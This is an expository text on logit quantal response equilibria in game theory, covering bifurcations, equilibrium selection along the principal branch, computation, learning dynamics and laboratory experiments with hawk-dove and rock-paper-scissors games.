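By the implicit function theorem, this formula is valid whenever I − DF is invertible. Each nearby λ then has exactly one fixed point close to x, and that point moves smoothly as λ changes. I − DF is singular only when 1 is an eigenvalue of DF, so equilibria can appear, merge or split only where this happens.

In the lopsided pennies game the eigenvalues are purely imaginary, so none ever equals 1, and the one equilibrium moves smoothly from uniform play to the Nash equilibrium. Column's probability of Left falls from 1/2 to 1/6, while Row's probability of Up rises from 1/2 to about 0.78 and then falls back to 1/2. In Jordan's ring, the equilibrium becomes unstable at λ = 2 because of the eigenvalues 1 ± i√3. Since neither equals 1, the fixed point continues and no others appear.

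### A stag hunt

Two hunters each choose between stag and hare. If both choose stag, each earns 4. A hunter who chooses stag alone earns 0, and one who chooses hare earns 3 whatever the other does. In one Nash equilibrium both hunt stag, in another both hunt hare, and in a third each hunts stag with probability 3/4.

If the other hunter chooses stag with probability p, stag is worth 4p − 3 more than hare. Each hunter's response rises with the other's probability, so, as in the coordination game, both must have the same p at a fixed point:

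p = L(λ(4p − 3)).

We cannot solve this for p, but we can solve it for λ:

λ = ln(p/(1 − p)) / (4p − 3).

*Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (2017) uses the same trick for two-player, two-action games in general, with a separate noise level for each player.

The formula gives two curves. On the hare curve, λ rises from 0 to infinity as p falls from 1/2 to 0. Between p = 1/2 and p = 3/4, λ would be negative, so there are no equilibria. On the stag curve, λ goes to infinity as p approaches 3/4 or 1, and has a minimum of about 3.59 at p ≈ 0.925. Every λ above this minimum has two equilibria on the stag curve.

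| λ | Hare curve | Stag curve, lower part | Stag curve, upper part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | none | none |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | none | none |
| 1 | 0.06 | none | none |
| 3.59 | below 0.001 | 0.925 | 0.925 |
| 5 | below 0.001 | 0.829 | 0.992 |
| 10 | below 0.001 | 0.782 | above 0.999 |

The eigenvalues of DF are ±4λp(1 − p). On the hare curve they never exceed 0.42 in size, so play returns to the equilibrium after a small disturbance under all three adjustment processes. At λ = 5, they are ±0.16 on the upper part of the stag curve, which is therefore stable, and ±2.8 on the lower part, which is unstable. The lower equilibrium separates the shared starting points that lead to stag from those that lead to hare.

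The two parts meet at λ ≈ 3.59, where the larger eigenvalue is exactly 1. This kind of meeting is called a fold. As λ falls towards 3.59, the denominator in the formula for dx/dλ approaches zero and the upper equilibrium drops faster and faster.

Suppose the hunters start near the upper equilibrium at λ = 5 and gradually become noisier. They hunt stag at least 92% of the time until λ reaches 3.59. Below that, no equilibrium remains nearby, and play jumps to hare. If λ then rises again, they stay at hare. *Hysteresis effects of changing parameters of noncooperative games* (2010) describes similar jumps in a coordination game where the players prefer different outcomes. The number of equilibria switches between one and three, and very small changes in the players' precisions can change play greatly. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* connects such jumps to changes over time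 in how much reinforcement learners explore at random.

### Folds and pitchforks

In the coordination game, where a match pays 1, fifty-fifty is an equilibrium at every λ, and two more equilibria branch off from it at λ = 2. On a graph of p against λ, the three curves look like a pitchfork. Above λ = 2, the old equilibrium is unstable and the new ones are stable. At the stag hunt's fold, by contrast, the new pair appears far from the hare equilibrium and has no effect on it.

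The pitchfork depends on an exact symmetry between A and B. If each player also earns a bonus d for choosing A, whatever the other does, the equation becomes p = L(λ(2p − 1 + d)). For any small d > 0, the pitchfork splits into a smooth curve and a separate fold. With d = 0.1, the curve from uniform play rises smoothly toward A, and the other two equilibria appear at a fold at λ ≈ 2.74, near p = 0.24. With d = 0.01, the fold is at λ ≈ 2.13.

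At λ = 3, the game has three equilibria when d is between about −0.14 and 0.14. This range narrows as λ falls and shrinks to the single point d = 0 at λ = 2. The edges of the range are lines of folds, and the point where they meet is called a cusp. *On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations in quantal-response equilibria* (Harris, McCallum and Harre, 2023) proves that two-player, two-action games under logit choice have no singularities more complicated than folds and cusps.

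### Where the curves end

McKelvey and Palfrey proved that if a sequence of logit equilibria converges as λ goes to infinity, its limit is a Nash equilibrium. Suppose instead that in the limit some player gives positive probability to an action that earns c less than another, where c > 0. Payoffs are continuous, so for large λ the gap is at least c/2. The logit formula then makes the worse action's probability at most exp(−λc/2), which goes to zero, contradicting its positive probability in the limit.

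Zhang (2012), in *Evolutionary games and equilibrium selection*, extends the theorem to any continuous choice function in which the probability of a worse action, relative to that of a better one, falls to zero as λ grows. Goeree and colleagues' regularity axioms do not guarantee this condition. For example, a player who follows the logit formula half the time and otherwise picks uniformly at random satisfies all four axioms. In the prisoner's dilemma, this player cooperates at least 25% of the time at every λ, so play never approaches mutual defection.

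The converse of the theorem is false, because some Nash equilibria are not limits of logit equilibria. Zhang gives the example of a game with punishment. Player 1 can pay 1 to give player 2 a benefit of 2. If player 1 refuses, player 2 can pay 1 to fine player 1 an amount β. Player 2's strategy is the probability of punishing a refusal.

With β = 5, it is a Nash equilibrium for player 1 to refuse and player 2 never to punish. It is also an equilibrium for player 1 to give and player 2 to punish refusals with any probability of at least 1/5, since player 2 then never has to carry out the threat. Of these probabilities, only 1/5 and 1/2 are limits of logit equilibria. The limit of 1/2 arises because player 2 loses almost nothing by being a punisher when refusals are rare enough, so a noisy player 2 is equally likely to choose either strategy.

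### Purification

Harsanyi's purification theorem, which justifies mixed equilibria through small private fluctuations in payoffs, runs in the opposite direction to the limit theorem. It starts from a Nash equilibrium and finds equilibria of noisy games that approach it. For logit choice we can see why this works by rewriting the fixed-point equations as

uₐ(x) − u_b(x) = (1/λ) ln(xₐ/x_b)

for each pair of a player's actions a and b. When 1/λ = 0, these are the indifference conditions of a fully mixed Nash equilibrium. If the derivative matrix of those conditions is invertible, the implicit function theorem applies again, this time with 1/λ as the variable. It gives exactly one curve of logit equilibria that ends at the Nash equilibrium.

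In the stag hunt, the condition is 4p − 3 = (1/λ) ln(p/(1 − p)), so for large λ there is an equilibrium at p ≈ 3/4 + (ln 3)/(4λ), on the lower part of the stag curve. If the noise comes from private moods that slightly affect each hunter's payoffs, hunters at this equilibrium choose stag about three quarters of the time without deliberately randomizing.

But the largest eigenvalue at this equilibrium grows like 3λ/4, so the equilibrium is unstable at every precision at which it exists. Purification removes the objection that an indifferent player has no reason to choose the right probabilities, but it gives no reason to expect a population to arrive at them. The same argument is more useful in the pennies game, because the curve that begins at uniform play ends at the mixed equilibrium.

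### The principal branch

McKelvey and Palfrey also showed that for almost every game, one curve, which they called the principal branch, runs from uniform play at λ = 0 to a single Nash equilibrium. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have zero volume in the space of payoff tables.

Zhang's version of the proof treats λ as an unknown alongside the N probabilities. This gives N equations in N + 1 unknowns, so the solutions should form curves. For almost all payoffs they do, and the curves are smooth and never cross. A curve can turn back at a fold, where λ stops rising and starts to fall, but it can't end at a finite positive λ.

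At λ = 0, uniform play is the only solution. The curve that starts there can't return to λ = 0, because it would have to end at a second solution. It also can't stop, and its probabilities stay between 0 and 1, so λ must go to infinity along it. By the limit theorem, the curve approaches a Nash equilibrium. For games with special payoffs, Zhang proves a weaker result, that some connected set of equilibria joins uniform play to at least one Nash equilibrium.

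The principal branch can itself turn back. Along it, λ rises where the index is +1 and falls where it is −1. Fixed points with index −1 are always unstable, so every stretch on which λ falls is unstable. Players whose precision rises steadily could not follow the branch around such a turn and would have to jump.

Bland and Turocy (2024), in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation*, describe all the other curves as joining two Nash equilibria and turning back at least once at a finite λ. The stag curve does this, joining the equilibrium where both hunt stag to the mixed one. But a curve can also be a closed loop with no Nash equilibrium on it.

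Harris and colleagues found the phenomenon behind such loops, in games like the prisoner's dilemma that have only one Nash equilibrium. They call it a "pleated loop", a pair of pitchforks that face each other. For example, suppose two players earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and the other player earns 0.9. Defecting gains 2 against a cooperator but only 0.1 against a defector. If player 2 cooperates with probability q, player 1 cooperates with probability

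p = L(−λ(0.1 + 1.9q)),

and the same equation holds with p and q exchanged.

There is one logit equilibrium when λ is below about 3.7 or above about 30, and three in between. At λ = 10, both players cooperate 8% of the time in one equilibrium, which is unstable. In each of the two stable ones, one player cooperates 26% of the time and the other 0.3%. The player who cooperates more often faces someone who nearly always defects, so defecting gains only about 0.1, and noise often outweighs that gain. The other player gains about 0.6 by defecting and so almost always defects. Once λ is above 30, even a gain of 0.1 is enough to make both players almost always defect.

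If the players differ slightly, the two pitchforks break up. The principal branch then passes smoothly through one of the unequal equilibria. The other unequal equilibrium and the unstable one join at both ends to form the closed loop.

Experimenters could therefore observe two stable patterns of play in a game where defecting is always better, which they could not have predicted by counting the game's Nash equilibria.

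### Which Nash equilibrium does the branch select?

McKelvey and Palfrey proposed using the end of the principal branch to select one Nash equilibrium when a game has several. In the stag hunt, this method selects hare. When the other hunter is equally likely to choose either option, hare earns 3 and stag earns 2, so hunters choose hare more often as soon as λ is positive, which makes stag even less attractive. The branch can't cross p = 1/2 because F(1/2) = L(−λ) is below 1/2 at every positive λ.

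Hare is also the risk-dominant equilibrium, as John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten defined the term. In a two-player, two-action coordination game, this is the equilibrium with the larger product of the losses each player would take by deviating alone. Those losses are 1 and 1 when both hunt stag and 3 and 3 when both hunt hare, so the product is 1 for stag and 9 for hare, even though both hunters would earn more from stag.

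Theodore Turocy's *A dynamic homotopy interpretation of the logistic quantal response equilibrium correspondence* (2005) claimed that the principal branch always leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium in such games. Zhang found a mistake in the proof, and Zhang and Hofbauer's *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in 2×2 coordination games* (2016) confirms that the branch need not lead there. A game with unequal stakes can be a counterexample.

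| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses A | 8, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 chooses B | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

The products are 8 × 1 = 8 for A and 3 × 3 = 9 for B, so B is risk-dominant, but the principal branch leads to A. Against an opponent who chooses fifty-fifty, player 1 gains 2.5 from A, while player 2 gains only 1 from B. With the same λ, player 1 therefore moves towards A faster than player 2 moves towards B. At λ = 0.4, player 1 chooses A 72% of the time and player 2 chooses it 49% of the time. At λ = 1, the figures are 99% and 73%.

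If we divide player 1's payoffs by ten, the branch leads to B. The Nash equilibria do not change, and neither does risk dominance, since both products shrink by the same factor. So logit selection with a shared λ depends on how large one player's payoffs are relative to the other's, a comparison that standard game theory avoids. The comparison is reasonable if the payoffs are sums of money and the players are alike, but harder to defend if the payoffs are utilities, whose units are arbitrary for each person.

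Zhang's theorem identifies games in which the conflict does not arise. If the product and the sum of the deviation losses are both larger at the same equilibrium, the branch selects that equilibrium for any single-peaked shock distribution that is the same for both players. The theorem does not cover the game in the table above, where the product is larger at B but the sum is larger at A, by 9 to 6.

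Friedman and Mauersberger (2022), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry*, reach essentially the same conditions without following any curve. They consider all regular choice functions that both players share, that depend only on payoff differences and that ignore the actions' labels. They map every profile that could be an equilibrium under at least one such function. If the region these profiles form connects uniform play to only one Nash equilibrium, logit choice must select that equilibrium.

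Outside these conditions the choice rule could matter, but Zhang's calculations for six kinds of noise show that it matters little. With the logarithmic cost −Σ ln yⱼ, the branch selects the equilibrium with the larger sum of square roots of the deviation losses. In the table, this sum is √8 + √1 ≈ 3.83 for A and 2√3 ≈ 3.46 for B. For logit and the other rules, comparing these sums is a good approximation.

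It also gives a useful estimate for the punishment game, where the branch should lead to giving when the fine β is above about 4. At β = 5 it does. At β = 4 it ends at refusal, but the limit alone doesn't show that the probability of giving first rises to about 70% near λ = 1.75, before falling to 22% at λ = 2.5.

With three or more actions, the selected equilibrium can depend on an action that is strictly dominated, meaning that some other action is always better. Zhang proves that for any strict symmetric equilibrium of a symmetric two-player game, adding a single strictly dominated action can make the branch select that equilibrium. In the example below, each entry is the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

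| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 6 |

Without C, the branch leads to A. C is always worse than B, so rational players would ignore it. But noisy players choose C a third of the time at λ = 0, and B does very well against it. By the time λ is high enough to eliminate C, most players have settled on B, which then earns more than A. Zhang thinks this sensitivity to C favours the model, because Cooper and colleagues found in 1990 that dominated actions nobody ends up choosing can affect which equilibrium laboratory subjects reach.

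### If precision has to be learned

The argument for using the principal branch to predict play is that people estimate payoffs more accurately as they gain experience, so λ would rise over time and play would move along the branch. In the process that Compte describes, play follows the branch only while iteration stays stable.

Compte proves that as the increments in λ become small, this process follows the principal branch at least until iteration becomes unstable or the branch turns back. In the stag hunt neither happens, so λ can rise without limit and the hunters end up choosing hare. In games with several equilibria, play may also jump to a stable equilibrium on another curve, and Compte could not rule out that the size of the increments determines which one.

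A game of timing shows how far from Nash equilibrium the process can stop. Two players each choose a date from 1 to 100 to take their share of a pie, whose size equals the first date chosen. Whoever goes first gets 70% of it, and they split it equally if they choose the same date. Each player wants to go just before the other, which pushes play towards the earliest dates. Compte finds that precision rises only to λ = 0.3, where the most common choice is date 42. If λ were higher, play would cycle until around λ = 30, where it would settle again with date 2 as the best choice. The fixed points move towards the earliest dates as λ rises, but players who learn in this way never get past the unstable range.

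### Computing a branch

The simplest way to compute an equilibrium is to apply F repeatedly, but when precision is high, this may cycle or move away from the equilibrium we want. Raising λ by small fixed amounts and solving again each time also fails wherever the branch turns back.

Gambit, a free software package for game theory, avoids both problems. It treats λ as an unknown, like the probabilities, and repeats two steps.

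1. The predictor takes a short step along the tangent to the curve.
2. The corrector uses Newton's method to bring the predicted point back to the curve.

In the stag hunt, the tangent at λ = 0 has dp/dλ = −0.25, so the prediction at λ = 0.1 is p = 0.475. This is not quite a fixed point, because F(0.475) ≈ 0.4725. One Newton correction gives 0.4723, which is correct to four decimal places. Newton's method needs I − DF to be invertible, but the equilibrium doesn't have to be stable, so the method can also follow unstable parts of the curve.

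Gambit measures its steps by distance along the curve rather than by the change in λ, so it can follow the curve around folds. The first step has length 0.03 by default. Each later step can be up to 10% longer than the last if the corrector converges quickly, or up to 10% shorter if it has trouble converging. As Gambit's *Quantal response equilibria* tutorial explains, users therefore can't choose in advance the values of λ at which the program reports equilibria, although a separate function solves for any value they want.

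The program never reaches infinite precision, so it needs a rule for stopping. A logit player with m actions earns within (ln m)/λ of the best available payoff, because that is the largest cost any mixed strategy can have in the cost model. Older versions of Gambit stopped at λ = 1,000,000 by default. Since version 16.2.0, Gambit has stopped when no player could gain more than a small fraction of the game's payoff range by switching.

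Bland and Turocy report that, in practice, most of the running time goes into the payoff calculations for the Jacobian. Each entry is the rate at which one player's payoff from one action changes with another player's probability of some action, averaged over everything the remaining players might do. With ten players and three actions each, there are 810 entries, and each is a sum over 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations of the remaining players' actions.

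Games with several moves are harder to solve, because a strategy is a complete plan for every situation a player might face. A player with ten decisions between two options has up to 1,024 plans. Hou (2026), in *Selecting Normal-Form Nash Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, replaces plans with the sequences of moves a player can make, and there are only 21 of these in this case. The method starts from any chosen profile and follows a path of logit equilibria to a Nash equilibrium without listing the plans.

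No such shortcut removes the underlying difficulty. In 2010 Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis defined FIXP, the class of problems that amount to finding a fixed point of a continuous map built from basic arithmetic, maxima and minima. They proved that finding a Nash equilibrium in games with three or more players is as hard as any problem in the class. Since the principal branch ends at a Nash equilibrium, a method that could trace it quickly and accurately to the end in every game would solve every problem in FIXP quickly.

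Much of the difficulty comes from requiring accurate probabilities, because probabilities that nearly satisfy the equations can still be far from an exact solution. Even finding a three-player Nash equilibrium to within any fixed distance below 1/2 is at least as hard as the square-root sum problem, which asks whether a sum of square roots of whole numbers is below a given number.

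## Do learners and laboratory subjects end up at the stable fixed points?

The stability results so far assume that players know the current choice probabilities. People usually see only what others did, one choice at a time, and must estimate the probabilities from those choices. Stochastic fictitious play models such learners, and the perturbed best response dynamic, dx/dt = F(x) − x, describes where they end up.

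### Learning from a tally

In stochastic fictitious play, the same players repeat a game many times. Each keeps a tally of what every opponent has chosen, expects the opponent to go on choosing with those frequencies, and makes one noisy choice. Let Z(t) be the list of frequencies after t rounds. In the next round, players draw their actions with the probabilities F(Z(t)). If c(t+1) records these draws, with a 1 for each chosen action and a 0 for the others, the tally becomes

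Z(t+1) = Z(t) + (c(t+1) − Z(t)) / (t + 1).

The average value of c(t+1) is F(Z(t)), so the expected change in the tally is

(F(Z(t)) − Z(t)) / (t + 1).

This is partial adjustment with a step size of 1/(t+1). Each round also adds a random error, because a player chooses one action rather than a list of probabilities.

The step sizes explain why the errors stop mattering. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the remaining steps always add up to enough to carry beliefs across the box. The sum of the squared steps is finite, and the variance of the accumulated errors is proportional to it. After n rounds, the combined standard deviation of all later errors is at most 1/(2√n) for any one probability, which is 0.05 after 100 rounds and 0.005 after 10,000. Mathematicians call this way of replacing a random process with a differential equation stochastic approximation.

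The shrinking steps also slow the process. One unit of time in the differential equation passes each time the number of rounds, n, grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). A disturbance along an eigenvector of DF with real eigenvalue μ therefore changes like n^(μ − 1).

Beliefs can move toward or away from an equilibrium extremely slowly. In the coordination game where matching pays 1, the largest eigenvalue at fifty-fifty is 0.9 when λ = 1.8. A disturbance then shrinks like n^(−0.1), and halving it takes about a thousand times as many rounds as the players have already played. At λ = 3, the eigenvalue is 1.5, and a disturbance grows only like √n. Beliefs that are 0.01 away from fifty-fifty after 100 rounds are about 0.1 away after 10,000. A laboratory session of 80 rounds may well end before anyone could tell a stable equilibrium from an unstable one by watching beliefs.

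### Where beliefs end up

Drew Fudenberg and David Kreps introduced stochastic fictitious play in 1993 to fix a defect of the original version. In the original, players best respond exactly, so beliefs can approach a mixed equilibrium while every player makes a definite choice in every round, and behaviour never reaches the equilibrium. With noise, the choice probabilities are F(Z), and since F is continuous, they converge whenever beliefs do. Fudenberg and Kreps proved convergence for games with two players and two actions each. Benaïm and Hirsch extended the result to some games with more players, also with two actions each.

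The general theorem is that, with probability one, beliefs approach the chain recurrent set of the perturbed best response dynamic. A state belongs to this set if play can return to it by following the dynamic with occasional tiny jumps. Hofbauer and Sandholm explain the need for the jumps with a flow on a circle that moves clockwise everywhere except at one rest point. Without jumps, every path ends at the rest point. A random process with the same average motion eventually jumps past it each time, so it keeps travelling round the whole circle.

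Hofbauer and Sandholm use this theorem to extend their global convergence results to beliefs. Where those results give a single fixed point, beliefs converge to it with probability one. In larger games with strategic complements and several fixed points, the proof does not rule out that beliefs stay forever on one of the surfaces between the basins. In potential games, beliefs converge to a stable fixed point if the dynamic is smooth and no eigenvalue of DF has real part 1 at any fixed point.

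In the coordination game at λ = 3, learners therefore end up choosing A either 7% or 93% of the time. Random errors eventually push them off the fifty-fifty point, and early luck strongly influences which way they go, because each choice shifts the tally more when the tally is short.

Some learning algorithms have the same rest points. A Q-learner estimates the value of each action from the rewards it has received. With softmax exploration, which is computer scientists' name for logit choice, it picks actions with probabilities proportional to exp(λ × estimated value). In the usual continuous model, the growth rate of an action's probability xₐ is uₐ − (1/λ) ln xₐ, minus the player's average of that expression over all actions. At an interior rest point the expression is the same for every action, which gives the logit formula. If all players share one λ, a small disturbance near a rest point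 follows dz/dt = (1/λ)(DF z − z), so the test for stability is again whether every eigenvalue of DF has a real part below 1. Leonardos and colleagues proved that such learners converge to the single logit equilibrium of a weighted zero-sum network. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* extends convergence to zero-sum networks in which players move through a fixed number of stages. The players shift probability towards actions with higher estimated payoffs, while an entropy term pulls them back towards uniform choice. With noise of the right size, their final probabilities, and not just the averages over time, are within ε of a Nash equilibrium after a number of iterations that grows like 1/ε, apart from logarithmic factors. These players know the whole game and see one another's current probabilities, so the theorem does not cover algorithms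 that learn only from their own rewards.

### Predicting play that never settles

If a game's only fixed point is unstable, beliefs have no stable point to converge to. In Shapley's 1964 example, fictitious play approaches a cycle, now called the Shapley polygon. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) describes convergence to this cycle as surprisingly robust because it also occurs under the replicator dynamic and multiplicative weights, a standard learning algorithm.

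Michel Benaïm, Josef Hofbauer and Ed Hopkins showed in 2009 that average play can still be predictable if players give recent rounds more weight, for example by counting each round 0.8 times as much as the one after it. When players weight all rounds equally, their beliefs move in ever smaller steps, so each trip round the polygon takes longer than the last. The latest trip always makes up the same large share of the whole history, so the average keeps swinging. When recent rounds get more weight, the step size stays constant, beliefs go round at a steady pace, and the average settles down. With little noise, it approaches the time average of the Shapley polygon, or TASP.

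In a symmetric rock-paper-scissors game, the TASP and the Nash equilibrium are both at the centre of the triangle, so average play can't be used to tell them apart. Testing the prediction requires a game in which the two points differ.

### One population of hawks and doves, or two

The hawk–dove game gives a simpler test of stability, because the same payoffs lead to different predictions depending on who meets whom. Two players contest a resource worth 12. Two hawks fight, at a total cost of 18. A hawk takes the whole resource when it meets a dove, and two doves share it. Each player also gets 3 regardless of the outcome. The table gives the row player's payoff.

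| | Opponent plays Hawk | Opponent plays Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 0 | 15 |
| Dove | 3 | 9 |

If a share s of the opponents play Hawk, Hawk's advantage is 6 − 9s, which is zero at s = 2/3. The game has a symmetric Nash equilibrium in which everyone plays Hawk two thirds of the time, and two asymmetric ones in which one player plays Hawk and the other plays Dove.

Suppose first that everyone belongs to one population and plays against everyone else. The noisy response to s is L(λ(6 − 9s)), so DF is the single number −β, where β = 9λs(1 − s). DF is negative because more hawks make Hawk less attractive, so the mixed equilibrium is stable under gradual adjustment at every λ.

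Now suppose that there are two populations and that members of each meet only members of the other. At the symmetric equilibrium, the Jacobian is

| | Change in population 1 | Change in population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Population 1's response | 0 | −β |
| Population 2's response | −β | 0 |

Its eigenvalues are −β and β. The first belongs to disturbances that make both populations more hawkish, and these die out. The second belongs to disturbances that make one population more hawkish and the other less. These two changes reinforce each other, and the symmetric equilibrium becomes unstable when β exceeds 1, at λ ≈ 0.46. Above that precision the populations should split. At λ = 1, the stable equilibria have 99.6% hawks in one population and 5% in the other.

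Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, ran this game with 94 students in eight sessions. Each session had 20 two-minute periods. Subjects started each period with a random action, could switch whenever they liked, and earned money continuously against the current mix of their opponents' actions. For ten periods everyone played against everyone else, and for the other ten each half of the group played only against the other half. The instructions mentioned both arrangements, but subjects did not know which one was in force, and the screen looked the same in both.

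In the one-population periods, the share of hawks reached about two thirds within seconds and stayed there. In the two-population periods the halves moved apart, and by the end of a period the share of hawks was 60 percentage points higher in one half than in the other. The gap in the one-population periods was 23 points, close to the 21 or so that chance alone would produce. In 71 of the 72 two-population periods that Oprea and colleagues checked for this, one half ended above two thirds hawks and the other below. This outcome is striking because it pays hawks 15 and doves only 3, which gave half the subjects a strong reason to resist it.

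The split was incomplete in the way noisy choice predicts. In the hawkish half, about one player in six was playing Dove, while in the dovish half between one and two in six were playing Hawk. A lone dove among the hawks loses 6, and a lone hawk among the doves loses only 3, so logit players should make the second mistake more often.

Other features fit the differential equation less well. Both halves first became more hawkish, at times beyond two thirds, before they separated, which Oprea and colleagues tentatively attribute to vendettas. Subjects also carried habits from one period to the next, whereas in the differential equation only the current state matters. The half that had been hawkish in the previous period became hawkish again about 90% of the time if the random starting actions favoured it, and about half the time if they favoured the other half.

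The experimenters based their predictions on the replicator dynamic and a wider family of dynamics in which actions with higher payoffs always spread, neither of which includes logit noise. When noise is small, the difference matters little for stability. *A Note on Best Response Dynamics* (1999) finds that the perturbed best response dynamic with small noise behaves like a broad class of evolutionary dynamics near mixed equilibria.

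The time allowed probably matters more. In Daniel Friedman's 1996 experiment, subjects played any one game for only 10 to 16 rounds, with everyone moving at once. Two-population play came within one player of a lopsided equilibrium in only 14% of cases.

### Adding noise to the hawk–dove predictions

Benndorf and Martínez-Martínez (2017), in *Perturbed Best Response Dynamics in a Hawk-Dove Game*, tested what logit noise adds. They used data from Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2016), in *Equilibrium selection with coupled populations in hawk–dove games*, an experiment with the same payoffs in which subjects played against both their own group and the other one. Let k be the weight on the other group, so that k = 0 is the one-population game and k = 1 the two-population game. At the symmetric equilibrium, the eigenvalues of DF are −β and β(2k − 1). The groups should split when the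 second exceeds 1, or

k > 1/2 + 1/(2β).

Without noise, β is infinite and the groups should start to split at k = 1/2. With noise, they need stronger coupling, for example k ≈ 0.77 at λ = 0.85 and k ≈ 0.60 at λ = 2.51.

The experiment had six sessions of 24 subjects, each divided into two groups of 12. Every session covered all six values of k from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, for 210 seconds each, and the analysis uses the last 60 seconds of each. Noise leads to two predictions that hold at any precision. For k below 1/2, the share of hawks should lie between 1/2 and 2/3 rather than at 2/3. At k = 0.6, the gap between the groups should be smaller than the 5/6 that the noise-free theory gives.

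The data fit both predictions. The share of hawks for k up to 0.4 averaged 0.583, and the six session averages ran from 0.551 to 0.597. The gap at k = 0.6 averaged 0.293 and ranged from 0.126 to 0.653. All six sessions agreed with each prediction, so a one-sided sign test gives p = 1/64 ≈ 0.016, the lowest value possible with six observations. The gap was also smaller at k = 0.8 than at k = 1, whereas the noise-free theory predicts a complete split at both.

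These tests don't depend on an estimate of λ, but they are weaker than they look. The 2016 paper had already reported that subjects departed from the noise-free predictions, so the noisy model explains results that were already known. Explaining the two departures also takes very different amounts of noise. With λ = 2.51, the best single value for the whole data set, the logit model predicts a gap of about 0.28 at k = 0.6, close to the average of 0.293. But it predicts 64% hawks in the mixed treatments, where subjects chose Hawk 58% of the time. Matching that share requires λ ≈ 0.45, and at that value the groups would not split even at k = 1.

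In every session, the hawk shares in the mixed treatments correspond to a lower precision (0.2 to 0.63) than the one Benndorf and Martínez-Martínez fitted to all the treatments together (0.85 to 3.21). Something other than logit noise probably lowered the share of hawks. Risk aversion could be the cause, since Hawk pays 0 or 15 and Dove pays 3 or 9, but it should also have lowered the share among the subjects of Oprea and colleagues, who played Hawk two thirds of the time with the same payoffs.

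Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2021) later extended the design to 48 variants of coupled two-action games. The theory predicts ten kinds of outcome, including some in which one group mixes and the other does not. The data largely matched these predictions, again with systematic deviations.

### A fourth action as an indicator

Hawk–dove has stable equilibria under either arrangement. Rock-paper-scissors is a harder test, because some versions have a single equilibrium that is unstable. In *Testing the TASP*, Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2010) added a fourth action, called Dumb, to rock-paper-scissors. Dumb earns 90 against each of the other three actions and 0 against itself, and each of the others earns 20 against it. Among the original three actions, a win pays 120 and a tie 90 in the unstable game, a win pays 150 and a tie 60 in the stable game, and a loss pays 0 in both. Both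 games have the same single Nash equilibrium, which puts probability 1/2 on Dumb and 1/6 on each of the others.

The two games also have the same logit equilibrium at every λ. It gives rock, paper and scissors the same probability m, and because a win and a tie add up to 210 in both games, each of the three has the same expected payoff in one game as in the other. Any consistent difference in play between the games must come from something the logit equilibrium leaves out.

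The Jacobian differs, however. For disturbances that shift probability among rock, paper and scissors, its eigenvalues are

- λm(30 ± 104i) in the unstable game
- λm(−15 ± 130i) in the stable game.

The second pair has a negative real part at every λ. The first pair crosses 1 at λ ≈ 0.17, where m ≈ 0.20. Above that λ, beliefs should cycle, and with little noise Dumb should disappear. If the cycle is wide enough, one of the other three actions always earns at least 90, so nobody gains by choosing Dumb. The TASP prediction for Dumb is therefore zero, while the Nash prediction is 50%.

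In the main experiment, 144 subjects in 12 sessions played one of the games for 80 rounds against randomly drawn opponents. In half the sessions, each payoff unit was worth 2.5 times as much money as in the others.

| Game | Low pay: share choosing Dumb | High pay: share choosing Dumb |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable | 37% | 26% |
| Stable | 42% | 38% |

Subjects chose Dumb least often in the unstable game with high pay, where instability should be strongest in theory. The difference in frequency between the games is statistically significant with high pay but not with low pay. Subjects also stated their expectations each round. In three of the four treatments, these changed about a quarter less from round to round in the second half than in the first, but in the unstable game with high pay they changed only 2% less.

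But 26% is far from zero, and the share of Dumb rose over time in every treatment. Cason and colleagues ran six more sessions of 160 rounds with high pay. In the second half of these, Dumb levelled off at 33–40% in the unstable game. The share remained higher in the stable game, where its estimated long-run value did not differ significantly from the Nash value of 50%.

The estimates of precision are the biggest difficulty. When λ was fitted to all subjects in a treatment together, it was between 0.01 and 0.03. At λ = 0.03, an action whose payoff is 10 units higher than another's is only 1.35 times as likely to be chosen, compared with 5.5 times at the threshold of 0.17. Even when the model allowed subjects to differ, 99% of the estimated distribution was below the threshold in every treatment. With these estimates, the theory therefore predicts that the equilibrium was stable in both games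 and that subjects should have behaved alike. The estimates are also inconsistent with the choice frequencies. At λ ≈ 0.02, the logit equilibrium puts a probability of 28% on Dumb, but subjects in the stable game chose it about 40% of the time.

It is also unclear whether subjects learned by fictitious play. The model that best fits their choices gives almost no weight to what the unchosen actions would have earned, so it is closer to simple reinforcement learning. But simulations of reinforcement learning produce no difference between the two games. For 92 of the 144 subjects, an unweighted tally best fitted their stated beliefs, and with such a tally the average over a cycle does not settle at the TASP.

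### Cycles in continuous time

Cason, Friedman and Hopkins dropped the Dumb strategy from their next experiment, *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game* (2013), and made adjustment nearly continuous. Eleven groups of eight subjects played in three-minute periods. Each subject saw a triangle of possible mixtures, coloured by what each would currently earn, and clicked on the one they wanted. Each cell of the payoff table gives the row player's payoff in the unstable game, then in the stable one.

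| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 60, 36 | 0, 24 | 66, 66 |
| Paper | 72, 96 | 60, 36 | 30, 30 |
| Scissors | 0, 24 | 72, 96 | 60, 36 |

Both games have the Nash equilibrium (1/4, 1/4, 1/2), where everyone earns 48. The two eigenvalues of DF there add up to λ times the difference between the payoff for a tie and the equilibrium payoff. This difference is 60 − 48 = 12 in the unstable game, where the eigenvalues are λ(6 ± 15.6i), and 36 − 48 = −12 in the other, where they are λ(−6 ± 15.6i). In the unstable game, the logit equilibrium loses stability at λ ≈ 0.18.

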